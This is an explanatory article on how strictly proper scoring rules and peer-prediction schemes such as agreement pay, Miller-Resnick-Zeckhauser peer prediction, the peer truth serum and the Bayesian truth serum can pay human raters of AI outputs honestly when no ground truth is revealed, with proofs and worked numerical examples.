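# Strictly proper scoring rules for paying human raters of model outputs when no ground truth is ever revealed

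## How raters are paid and what a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster based on the probability they reported and the outcome that followed. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, forecasters expect to earn more by reporting exactly what they believe than by reporting anything else. The best-known rule of this kind comes from weather forecasting, where the outcome is known the next day.

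Raters, the people whom AI companies pay to judge their models' outputs, make similar statements. When a rater labels a chatbot's answer "harmful", the company wants the rater's real opinion, but it usually never gets a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check the label against. It has only that label and perhaps a few from other raters. One family of payment schemes uses the other raters' reports in place of the missing answer. How much of the forecaster's guarantee still holds under these schemes depends on exactly what that guarantee was.

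### The work and the pay

Companies use most of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training a model that only continues text to act as an assistant. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the method into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters judged the same output, the company combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, it trains a second model, the reward model, to score any output in a way that reflects the rankings. Finally, it adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Because the reward model generalises from the rankings, a rater's mistake also affects how it scores outputs that no person will ever read.

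*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. They read a user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wanted, then rate and critique a set of generated responses. One instruction guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Anthropic confirmed to Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review.

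Pay varies widely. In a survey of 160 US data workers, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for such time. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes brokers such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, which supply coders, bankers and journalists at $150 an hour or more. On December 5, 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates on a job board, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, was $50. Advertised rates don't measure what people earn once unpaid hours are counted.

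Almost all of these figures are rates for time, but some payers pay per finished piece. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), which concerns chatbots that answer from retrieved documents, compared 7 internal workers on an hourly wage with 40 external workers who earned a fee per accepted conversation and might have to redo poor ones without pay. Under neither contract does pay depend on whether a judgement was correct. An hourly wage is the same for careful and careless labels until somebody notices the difference, and a fee per accepted piece rewards whatever the reviewer accepts. Time targets encourage carelessness. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work.

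Companies do check quality, mostly by deciding which raters to keep. According to Coyne, two common tests are comparing a rater's labels with "gold" labels that the designers supplied and measuring how often raters agree with each other. When OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, it tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 2022 work did no such filtering, apart from banning a few people whose data were very poor. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) hired 46 contractors at $35 an hour, had three of them judge each item, and could exclude them for failing attention checks or for low agreement with other annotators. So agreement with peers already affects some raters' livelihoods, usually without anyone calculating which behaviour it encourages.

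### Why nobody checks most judgements

A computer can test whether a program runs, but no objective test of this kind exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, as Josh Dzieza explains in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York magazine, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 carried as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). AI companies therefore pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. These criteria narrow the question, but someone still has to judge whether an output meets them, and checking that judgment properly means paying a second expert to repeat the work.

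Cost is only one reason for the missing answer, and the reasons matter for what a payment scheme can hope to recover.

Sometimes the truth exists but is expensive to obtain. A lawyer could look up every case that a model cites. A company's policy staff could rule on every borderline answer, but they lack the time, so they hire raters. Coyne calls this second arrangement *extension*, in which raters stand in for the designers and a label is wrong if the designers would have chosen differently. In these cases, the payer can always pay to have a small sample checked.

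In other cases the question has an answer that nobody will learn. For example, if a company withholds medical advice, no one will find out whether it would have hurt the person who asked for it. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) gives a similar example from science, where no one learns whether a study would replicate if no one attempts the replication. In these cases raters supply what Coyne calls *evidence* about a fact, and there may never be any other evidence.

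If the question is simply which of two answers people prefer, there may be no fact for raters to report. They may instead be exercising what Coyne calls *authority*, settling the matter as representatives of the public. Disagreement between them is then not a sign of error, and Coyne considers measures of agreement inappropriate. Rewording a question slightly can give it a correct answer. "Is this offensive?" may not have one, but "Would most people find this offensive?" does, and a large enough poll would reveal it. Instructions often don't make clear which kind of question raters are answering. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request that InstructGPT's raters make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless."

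### The definition, two rules and a proof

Suppose for now that the truth does come out. Let y be 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. A rater believes that it is harmful with probability p and reports a probability q. A scoring rule S(q, y) sets the payment, so the rater expects to receive

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule *proper* if no report yields a higher expected payment than q = p, and *strictly proper* if every other report yields a lower one. Higher scores are better here, which suits a payment. Much of the recent literature reverses the sign and treats scores as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

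The *quadratic rule*, which goes back to Brier in 1950, is

S(q, y) = 1 − (y − q)².

The proof that it is strictly proper takes three lines of algebra. The expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]
 = 1 − p + 2pq − q²
 = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The rater controls only q, which appears only in the last term. That term is zero when q = p and reduces the payment for any other q, so the honest report is the only best one.

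For a rater who believes that an output is harmful with probability 0.6, the rule works out as follows.

| Report q | Payment if harmful | Payment if harmless | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Under this rule, a small misreport reduces a rater's expected pay only slightly. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 loses 0.01 units on average by reporting 0.5, and 0.16 units by reporting 1.

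The *logarithmic rule* pays ln q if the output is harmful and ln(1 − q) if it is not. The slope of the expected payment is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive below q = p and negative above it, so this rule is strictly proper too. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily. A rater who reports 1 for an output that proves harmless loses an infinite amount. All the payments are zero or negative. The payer can add a constant to them or multiply them by a positive number and the rule stays strictly proper, but neither change removes the infinite loss, so in practice the payer would have to bar reports of exactly 0 and 1.

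Some plausible payment formulas give raters no reason to report their exact beliefs. Suppose a rater reports probability q that an output is harmful and earns q if it is, or 1 − q if it is harmless. With a belief of 0.6, the expected payment is 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, so the rater does best by claiming to be certain that the output is harmful. Another scheme pays 1 if the outcome the rater called more likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery class this *zero-one score* as proper but not strictly proper, because at a belief of 0.6 every report above 0.5 has the same expected payment of 0.6. A flat fee for each correct yes-or-no label similarly gives raters a reason to choose the more likely label but no reason to reveal how sure they are.

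Gneiting and Raftery also prove a theorem that covers all well-behaved strictly proper rules. Let G(p) be what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. A rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and the tangents to G give the rule's payments. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.5, where the forecaster knows least. Because G is strictly convex, someone who learns something relevant before reporting earns more on average than someone who does not. Liu and colleagues stress that average scores over the same set of outputs also rank raters by accuracy. Under the quadratic rule, if the true frequency of harm among similar outputs is p*, a report of q falls short of the best possible expected score by (q − p*)².

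### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the payer observes the outcome y and that the rater cannot affect it. If the report influences the outcome, an accurate report may no longer earn the most. Suppose a supervisor reads the rater's report q before deciding whether an output counts as harmful, and is swayed by it, so that the chance of a "harmful" verdict is 0.3 + 0.5q. A report of 0.6 is then accurate, since it produces a chance of exactly 0.6, and it earns 0.76 on average. A report of 1 raises the chance to only 0.8 but earns 0.80 on average, so the rater earns more by overstating.

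Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the highest expected score usually differs from the forecaster's belief. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules whose highest-scoring reports are arbitrarily close to accurate, provided the influence is bounded. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds that strictly proper rules do not deter experts from manipulating the outcome.

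The proof also assumed that the rater maximises expected money. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) states the formal condition that utility must be linear in the score. People who dislike risk will move their reports towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whatever the outcome. If the rater above valued each payment at its square root, the best report under the quadratic rule would drop from 0.60 to about 0.58. That distortion is small, and *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) mentions ways to correct scoring rules for other attitudes to risk, though the payer must first know the rater's attitude.

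A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honest reports only if the rater cares about this payment and no other consequence of the report, which is hard to ensure. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* gives an example in which the other consequence is the expert's own next payment. An expert receives one private signal on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and the outcome becomes public on Wednesday. A market scoring rule pays for each prediction according to how much it improves on the previous one. Under the logarithmic rule, and almost every other, the expert does better by not telling the truth on Sunday. A rater might similarly care about getting work next week, or want the model to behave in a certain way.

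Finally, the proof assumed that the rater already has a belief p, but raters may not have one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered without having an opinion or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. Using two datasets of ratings, they found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer reflect stable preferences. The problem is concentrated in value-laden questions such as harmfulness, where payers most need honest reports. A scoring rule can make it worthwhile for raters to report a belief they already hold, but whether it also makes forming one worthwhile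 depends on how much work that takes.

### Two raters and one output

When raters' payments depend on each other, their choices can be described in terms from game theory. A rater's *prior* is the set of probabilities they assign before examining an output. Their private conclusion from examining it is the *signal*, and the prior updated by the signal is the *posterior*. The *report* is what the rater tells the payer, and a *strategy* specifies a report for every possible signal. A strategy is *dominant* if it is best whatever the other raters do. A set of strategies, one for each rater, is an *equilibrium* if no rater can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain, but it is not dominant because it would be a poor choice if everyone else drove on the right.

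When the outcome is observed, honest reporting is a dominant strategy under a strictly proper rule, because a rater's score depends only on their own report and the outcome. When the report of a *peer*, another rater of the same output, replaces the outcome, the rater's best report depends on what the peer does. The most one can then ask for directly is a *truthful equilibrium*, in which honesty is best for each rater if the others are honest.

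In this example, 20% of outputs are harmful. Each rater examines an output and privately judges whether it is harmful. This judgment is the rater's signal, and a judgment of "harmful" is called a flag. Raters flag 60% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. Their signals are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether an output is harmful, one rater's signal tells us nothing more about another's. This condition would fail if two raters both reacted to the length of an answer.

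The overall rate of flags is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. This equals the share of harmful outputs only because missed harms and false alarms happen to be equally common. Harmful outputs account for 0.12 of the 0.20 flagged, so a rater who flags an output has a posterior probability of 0.6 that it is harmful, which is the belief in the table above. For a rater who does not flag, the posterior is 0.08/0.80 = 0.1.

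If the payer could observe the truth, the quadratic rule would pay an honest rater an average of 0.76 units after a flag and 0.91 otherwise, or 0.88 over all outputs. A rater who never examined the outputs and always reported the prior of 0.2 would average 0.84. Examining an output therefore raises the rater's average pay by 0.04 units, and the payer has to make the unit large enough for this increase to compensate for the effort.

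Now bring in the peer. Among 1,000 outputs, 200 are harmful and 800 are harmless, and the two raters' signals divide them like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Only the first rater flags | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Only the peer flags | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Neither flags | 32 | 648 | 680 |

The first rater flags 200 outputs, and the peer flags 80 of them, or 40%. Of the 800 that the first rater does not flag, the peer flags 120, or 15%. The posteriors give the same probabilities, 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 after a flag and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 without one. A rater's own signal is therefore evidence about the peer's. If the rater flags an output, the chance that the peer flags it rises from 20% to 40%, and if not, it falls to 15%. But because harm is rare and raters miss much of it, even a rater who has just flagged an output should think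 there is a 60% chance that the peer did not.

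## Scoring a rater against another rater's report

The simplest way to use a second rater is to pay both raters whenever their answers match. Suppose a match earns each of them 1 unit and a mismatch earns nothing. In the running example, a rater who judges an output harmful sees a 40% chance that the peer judged it harmful too. If the peer reports honestly, this rater earns 0.40 units on average by reporting "harmful" and 0.60 by reporting "not harmful". A rater who judges the output not harmful earns 0.85 by saying so and 0.15 by reporting "harmful". A rater therefore does best to report "not harmful" in either case, and the payer loses the reports of harm it was paying for.

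In *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction*, Frongillo and Witkowski (2017) state the condition under which agreement pay works: after every signal, the rater must think that the peer most likely had the same signal. With two labels, this means a probability above 50%. More skilful raters might meet this condition. If they flagged 90% of harmful outputs instead of 60%, a flag would imply a 65% chance that the peer flagged the output too. But even with these raters, the chance would fall to 36% if only 5% of outputs were harmful. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) consider agreement pay good enough when no answer is much more common than the others. In their example of a harder case, a worker thinks she sees a cat in a photograph from a collection that has few cats. If she isn't very sure, she may doubt that anyone else will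 report one.

### What agreement pay elicits

*Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) analyses all schemes that ask two people the same question and pay them more the closer their answers are. The best-known example is the ESP Game, an online game in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the partner may not know the species.

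Waggoner and Chen prove that for any question, such a scheme has a strict equilibrium in which both players give the answer that is correct according to their common knowledge. An equilibrium is *strict* if any player who deviates from it alone does worse. A fact is *common knowledge* if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. If one player cannot tell dachshunds from other dogs, "dog" may be common knowledge but "dachshund" is not, however sure the other player is.

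All four combinations of signals occur, so neither rater can be certain of the other's signal, and neither signal is common knowledge. The raters share only the prior, under which 80% of outputs are harmless, so the common-knowledge answer to "Is this output harmful?" is always "not harmful". The theorem does not rule out other equilibria. With the more skilful raters above and 20% of outputs harmful, honest reporting is also an equilibrium.

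Players who start from honest answers can also reason their way to something worse than common knowledge. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) gives an example with three possible situations, which have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is A in the first situation and B in the other two. One player can tell only whether the situation is the first, and the other only whether it is the third. An honest second player says B in the third situation and otherwise A, which is then slightly more likely to be right. When the first player learns that the situation is not the first, the right answer is certainly B, but there is a 58% chance that the situation is the second, in which case the partner will say A. So the first player says A too, to match. The second player's best response is then to say A every time, and they end up always giving an answer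 that both knew from the start to be wrong 60% of the time.

Waggoner and Chen prove that no formula based only on the reports can avoid this problem and make honesty strictly best in every population of raters. In their proof, one expert can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, but the other raters know nothing, so their reports do not vary with the output. The expert therefore faces the same peer reports after either signal, and any report that is best after one signal is also best after the other. To reward honesty strictly, the payer must know something about how the raters' signals are related.

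### Turning a label into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, solve the problem by assuming that the payer knows a lot. In the running example, the payer and the raters all know that 20% of outputs are harmful and how often raters flag harmful and harmless outputs. The method, which is the source of the name "peer prediction", was designed with product reviews, grant panels and academic refereeing in mind. It has four steps.

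1. For each possible label, the payer works out what an honest rater who gave it would believe about a peer. After "harmful", the chance that the peer flags the output is 0.40. After "not harmful", it is 0.15.
2. Each rater examines the output and reports a label, nothing more.
3. The payer picks another rater of the same output as the peer.
4. The payer treats the first rater's label as a forecast, 0.40 or 0.15, that the peer will report "harmful". A strictly proper scoring rule then sets the payment, with the peer's report as the outcome.

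The first two columns of numbers below are the payments under the quadratic rule, and the last two are what a rater expects to earn if the peer is honest.

| Report | Peer says "harmful" | Peer says "not harmful" | Expected after a flag | Expected after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| "Not harmful" | 0.2775 | 0.9775 | 0.6975 | 0.8725 |

Honest reporting now gives a rater the higher expected score in both cases. A rater who thinks the output should be flagged expects 0.76 for flagging it and 0.6975 for not flagging it. A rater who thinks it should not be flagged expects 0.8725 for leaving it unflagged and 0.81 for flagging it.

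A rater who reports "harmful" earns more when the peer disagrees, because the payer reads the label as a forecast that the peer has only a 0.40 chance of saying "harmful". The rater still has reason to report "harmful", as comparing the two labels within each column shows. Reporting "harmful" rather than "not harmful" earns 0.3625 units more if the peer says "harmful" and 0.1375 less if the peer says "not harmful". It therefore pays more on average if the chance that the peer says "harmful" is 40%, but not if it is 15%. The break-even point is 27.5%, halfway between the two forecasts.

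Raters don't have to do any of this arithmetic. If they trust the payer to calculate correctly and their peers to be honest, they can expect to earn the most by reporting what they concluded.

The method works with any strictly proper rule, and it can be useful even when harm is not rare. In Miller and colleagues' example, half of all products are good. Good products please 85% of buyers, and the rest please 45%. A disappointed buyer still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will be pleased, so paying her for agreement would lead her to hide her disappointment. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one.

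### The proof

The general argument needs one condition, *stochastic relevance*, which requires that different signals lead a rater to different beliefs about the peer's signal. Write g(x | s) for the probability that the peer's signal is x when the rater's own signal is s, and g(· | s) for the whole distribution. Let S be a strictly proper scoring rule. If the peer is honest, a rater who has signal s and reports a expects to earn

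Σₓ g(x | s) · S(g(· | a), x).

This is the expected score of a forecaster who believes g(· | s) and announces g(· | a). Because S is strictly proper, only the announcement g(· | s) maximises it. The honest report a = s produces this announcement, and under stochastic relevance any other report produces a different one and earns strictly less in expectation. The same holds for every rater and signal, so honest reporting by everyone is a strict equilibrium.

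Miller and colleagues show that stochastic relevance would hold with probability one if the prior and the raters' error rates were drawn at random from a continuous range. It fails, for example, when a population of raters flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, because a flag then gives no information about the output or about the peer's report.

However, raters have little incentive to be honest when their signals are only just relevant. With two labels and the quadratic rule, a false report lowers a rater's expected payment by the square of the difference between the two forecasts, here (0.40 − 0.15)² = 0.0625 units. If raters caught 30% of harmful outputs instead of 60%, the forecasts would be about 0.19 and 0.13, and the loss would be less than 0.003 units. The payer can compensate by multiplying all payments, but would then spend more overall.

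### What becomes of the guarantee

Honest raters still do strictly better than dishonest ones, as under a scoring rule with an observed outcome, but only if their peers are honest. If the peer labels everything "not harmful", a rater who thinks an output is harmful earns 0.84 by reporting "harmful" and 0.9775 by reporting "not harmful". It is therefore also an equilibrium for every rater to always report "not harmful", and Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that such equilibria can pay more than honesty.

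The honest equilibrium can withstand some dishonesty. Suppose the peer reports only a fraction of the outputs that they flag. A rater who flags an output then expects the peer to report "harmful" with probability 0.40 times that fraction. This stays above the break-even point of 0.275 as long as the peer reports at least 69% of their flags. Below that, the rater does better by not reporting their own flags either.

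The payment also depends less directly on the truth than before. It depends on how well a rater's label predicts the peer's, and the truth matters only because it makes the two signals agree more often than chance. Suppose a chemist is certain that an output is harmful because its innocent-looking cleaning recipe would release a toxic gas, but thinks that only one peer in five would notice. A 20% chance that the peer flags the output is below the break-even point, so the chemist would earn 0.80 on average by reporting honestly and 0.8375 by reporting "not harmful".

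This is consistent with the proof, which assumed that the payer's table of forecasts covers every signal a rater can have. The table omits the chemist's signal, harm that others will miss. Miller and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with an economist on a mixed grant panel who can guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal. They compare her to the employee in the economist Canice Prendergast's "yes-man" model, who partly reports what he thinks the boss will think. They advise asking separate questions about each aspect of the item, so that raters' other knowledge no longer helps them predict the peer's report. If groups of raters judge differently, the payer should also model each group separately. Neither step would help the chemist much unless some of the peers were chemists too.

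### The prior that the payer must know

To use the method, the payer needs the numbers 0.40 and 0.15. It can get both from pairs of honest reports on the same outputs, as the last column of the earlier table of 1,000 outputs shows, without learning which outputs were harmful or how many were. Miller and colleagues propose a more detailed version for sites with a long history of reviews. The site groups past products by the share of raters who liked them and counts the products in each group to get a prior. But the earlier raters must have been honest, and a payer that has been rewarding agreement may have a long record with almost no flags.

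If the payer sets the payments using wrong numbers, a dishonest report can earn more than an honest one. Suppose the payer keeps the payments above, but only 5% of the next batch of outputs are harmful, and the raters know it. A rater who sees something wrong with an output now gives it a 24% chance of being harmful and puts the chance that the peer flags it at 22%. An honest report earns 0.796 and "not harmful" earns 0.8235, so raters stop flagging. If 60% of the batch were harmful, raters who saw nothing wrong would put the chance of a peer's flag at 30% and would report "harmful" too. With these payments and error rates, honesty earns the most when the true share of harmful outputs is between about 8% and 55%, a wide range that excludes rare harms.

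The payments can also fail when the payer's numbers are right, because raters act on their own beliefs. A rater who expects little harm in the batch will behave like the raters in the 5% case, even if that expectation is wrong. Miller and colleagues suggest letting such raters state their beliefs about the batch so that the payer can use them in the calculation. The payer should collect these beliefs before showing the rater the output, because people may unconsciously adjust their view of the batch after seeing an example from it.

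Frongillo and Witkowski work out how much error a scheme can tolerate. If the payer wants equal protection against errors in every direction, the quadratic rule is best, because its break-even point is exactly halfway between the two forecasts. A rater's belief can then differ from the payer's figure by up to 12.5 percentage points either way without making a false report profitable. With the same forecasts, the logarithmic rule breaks even at 26.2%, so it tolerates an error of only 11.2 points above the lower forecast.

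### The peer truth serum

Another scheme goes back to agreement pay and corrects it for the popularity of each answer. Let R(x) be the share of earlier answers that were x. Under the *peer truth serum*, which Faltings and colleagues describe, a rater who reports x earns

c / R(x) if the peer also reports x, and 0 otherwise,

where c is a positive constant. Matching on a rare answer thus pays more than matching on a common one. In the example, with c = 1, two raters who both say "harmful" earn 1/0.2 = 5 units each, and two who both say "not harmful" earn 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the peer is honest, a rater who has flagged an output expects 0.40 × 5 = 2 units for saying so and 0.60 × 1.25 = 0.75 for denying it. A rater who has not flagged it expects 0.85 × 1.25 = 1.0625 for an honest report and 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 for a false one.

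A rater with signal s who reports y expects to earn c · g(y | s) / R(y). If R equals the rater's prior, the ratio g(y | s) / R(y) is the factor by which the signal changes the probability that the peer's answer is y. Honest reporting therefore maximizes expected pay exactly when this factor is largest for the rater's own signal, a condition that Faltings and colleagues call *self-predicting*. A flag doubles the probability that the peer also flags, from 0.2 to 0.4, and lowers the probability that the peer does not, from 0.8 to 0.6, so the condition holds.

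*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) points out that with only two labels, the condition holds whenever raters' signals are positively correlated. The payer no longer needs to know what raters believe after examining an output, and different raters can draw stronger or weaker conclusions from the same signal. Raters still need a common prior, and R has to be close to it. The paper argues that this requirement is much more realistic, since the payer can publish R and let raters adopt it as their prior. It also proves that, apart from changes of scale and similar adjustments, no other scheme works under exactly this condition.

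With three or more labels, positive correlation is not enough to make honest reporting the best choice under the serum. In an example with numbers from Frongillo and Witkowski, three labels, say "severe", "mild" and "harmless", have prior probabilities of 1%, 4% and 95%. After examining an output, a rater puts the chances that a peer will choose each label at 2%, 1% and 97%. The rater's best report is then "severe", because its probability has doubled. But a rater who found the output harmless might easily hold these beliefs, since the chance that the peer chooses something other than "harmless" has fallen from 5% to 3%. The large bonus for rare answers also creates an equilibrium in which everybody reports the rarest label.

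### Every single-label scheme as a scoring rule

Agreement pay, the method of Miller and colleagues and the peer truth serum all compare one label from each rater with one label from a peer. Frongillo and Witkowski characterise every scheme of this type. When there are two possible labels, the rater reports "harmful" if the chance that the peer will do so is above a cut-off, and "not harmful" if it is below. The cut-off differs between schemes. The table assumes, as before, that raters flag 60% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones, that they know the true share of harmful outputs, and that the payer set its payments for a share of 20%.

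| Scheme | Cut-off | True shares of harmful outputs for which honesty is best |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement pay | 50% | 40% to 90% |
| Miller and colleagues, quadratic rule | 27.5% | 8% to 55% |
| Peer truth serum | 20% | 4% to 36% |

The serum works best when harms are rare, and agreement pay works best when they are common. No single cut-off on the expected probability of a peer's flag works for every population. When 5% of outputs are harmful, a rater who judges an output harmful expects the peer to flag it with probability 22%. When 60% are harmful, a rater who judges an output harmless expects a flag with probability 30%. Any cut-off low enough for the first rater to report "harmful" honestly will also lead the second to report it falsely. Every scheme that collects a single label must therefore rely on an assumption about what raters believe.

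With three or more labels, the cut-off becomes a set of flat boundaries that divide all possible beliefs about the peer into regions, one for each label. Honest reporting is best if a rater's beliefs after each signal always fall in the region for that signal. Frongillo and Witkowski prove that payments can produce exactly those divisions that are *power diagrams*, a weighted version of the maps that assign each point to its nearest site. No payment formula can produce regions with curved borders, for example.

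They also prove that every scheme of this type is a case of Miller and colleagues' method, for some proper scoring rule and some choice of forecasts. The simplest example is agreement pay, which is the quadratic rule with "harmful" read as a forecast of 1 and "not harmful" as a forecast of 0, so that a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0. Agreement pay therefore scores every rater as if they were certain that the peer will agree, and it fails in the running example because a rater who flags an output has no such certainty. The peer truth serum gives raters the same incentives as the quadratic rule with forecasts of 0.3 and 0.1, whose midpoint is the serum's cut-off of 0.2.

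The scoring rule in this theorem is proper but may not be strictly proper, and some of the forecasts it needs may not be valid probabilities. When the regions for all the labels meet at a single point where every label has nonzero probability, the quadratic rule is always enough, as it is for agreement pay and the serum. A strictly proper rule therefore doesn't by itself make a scheme reward honesty. The payer also has to attach the right forecast to each label, and one label per rater on a single output doesn't give enough information to work out that forecast.

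## Asking raters to predict other raters' answers

A payer who doesn't know what raters believe about each other can ask them. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a scoring method that needs two answers from each rater, for example whether an output is harmful and what percentage of the other raters will say it is. The second answer supplies the forecast that the payer would otherwise have to calculate from a prior.

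### The Bayesian truth serum

Each rater's payment has two parts. The *information score* depends on the rater's label:

ln(share of raters who gave this label / geometric mean of the shares that raters predicted for it).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The score is positive if the label is more common than the crowd predicted, and negative if it is less common.

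The *prediction score* depends on the rater's forecast. If a rater predicts that a share y will say "harmful" and the actual share is f, the score is

f · ln(y/f) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − f)).

This is the logarithmic rule with the other raters' answers as the outcome. A perfect forecast earns zero and any other forecast earns less, so raters do best by predicting what they really expect.

It is less obvious why the information score rewards honesty. In the running example, a rater who flags an output as harmful expects 40% of the others to flag it too, and a rater who does not flag it expects 15%. The average prediction will fall between the two, so the rater who flags the output expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted. The other rater expects 85% to say "not harmful" and knows that some raters predict only 60%, so this rater expects "not harmful" to be more common than predicted.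 Both expect a bonus for answering honestly, even though the first believes that most raters disagree.

With a very large crowd of honest raters, the scores are as follows.

| | Output is harmful | Output is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say "harmful" | 60% | 10% |
| Mean prediction for "harmful" | 27.0% | 16.5% |
| Mean prediction for "not harmful" | 69.0% | 82.1% |
| Information score for "harmful" | +0.80 | −0.50 |
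| Information score for "not harmful" | −0.54 | +0.09 |

A rater who has flagged the output gives it a 0.6 chance of being harmful. Reporting the flag earns an average of 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.4 × 0.50 = +0.28, and hiding it earns an average of −0.6 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.09 = −0.29. A rater who has not flagged the output expects +0.03 for reporting that truthfully and −0.37 for falsely reporting "harmful".

The payer calculates the scores without using the share of harmful outputs or the raters' error rates. If only 5% of the next batch is harmful, raters who know this will lower their predictions, and the scores will adjust. A rater whose honest answer is to flag an output then expects +0.17 for reporting the flag and −0.15 for hiding it. Payments fixed in advance for a 20% share led such raters to stop flagging.

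The link to strictly proper scoring rules comes from Bayes' rule. Let T be the truth about the output, x the label a rater reports and k another rater's signal. If signals are independent given the truth, then

P(x | T) / P(x | k) = P(T | x, k) / P(T | k).

The left side is the ratio of the actual share of label x to the other rater's prediction of that share, and the information score is the average logarithm of this ratio. The right side is the factor by which the report x raises the other rater's probability of the truth. Suppose the output is harmful. One more flag raises the probability of harm from 0.6 to 0.9 for the 60% of raters who flagged the output, and from 0.1 to 0.4 for the other 40%. The average logarithm is 0.6 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.80, as in the table.

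The information score therefore works like a logarithmic score for a forecast of the truth, which the payer never sees. A rater with signal s who also knew k would believe P(T | s, k). The logarithmic rule pays most on average for that belief, and the rater produces it by reporting x = s.

The two scores add up to zero across the crowd, so raters earn nothing on average unless the payer adds a flat fee. A rater who never examined the outputs, always said "not harmful" and predicted 20% would average −0.14. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) describes a version that gives the information score more weight than the prediction score, which makes the total positive when raters are honest.

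### What raters must believe

The serum still requires raters to share a prior, though the payer need not know it. It also requires raters with the same signal to hold the same beliefs about everyone else. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013), who also tried the method on paid participants, doubt that real surveys meet either condition. They note that in practice people who give the same answer make quite different predictions, and that honesty is only one of several equilibria.

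The assumption that people treat their own opinion as evidence about others has better support. In a 1977 experiment, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" effect, but people applying Bayes' rule with only their own answer as data would show the same pattern.

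Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, adds that respondents must care about nothing except their score.

The chemist who recognises a toxic recipe violates the condition on beliefs, because she is certain of the harm but expects only 20% of raters to notice it. If the others predict 40% or 15% as before, their mean prediction for "harmful" will be about 18%. She earns +0.09 by reporting the harm and +0.01 by hiding it, so the serum does better here than payments based on a fixed prior. The margin is narrow, though, and if she expected only 15% to notice, she would earn −0.15 by reporting the harm and +0.05 by hiding it. Prelec's result protects raters who expect to be in the minority, provided that the other raters' predictions allow for such minorities.

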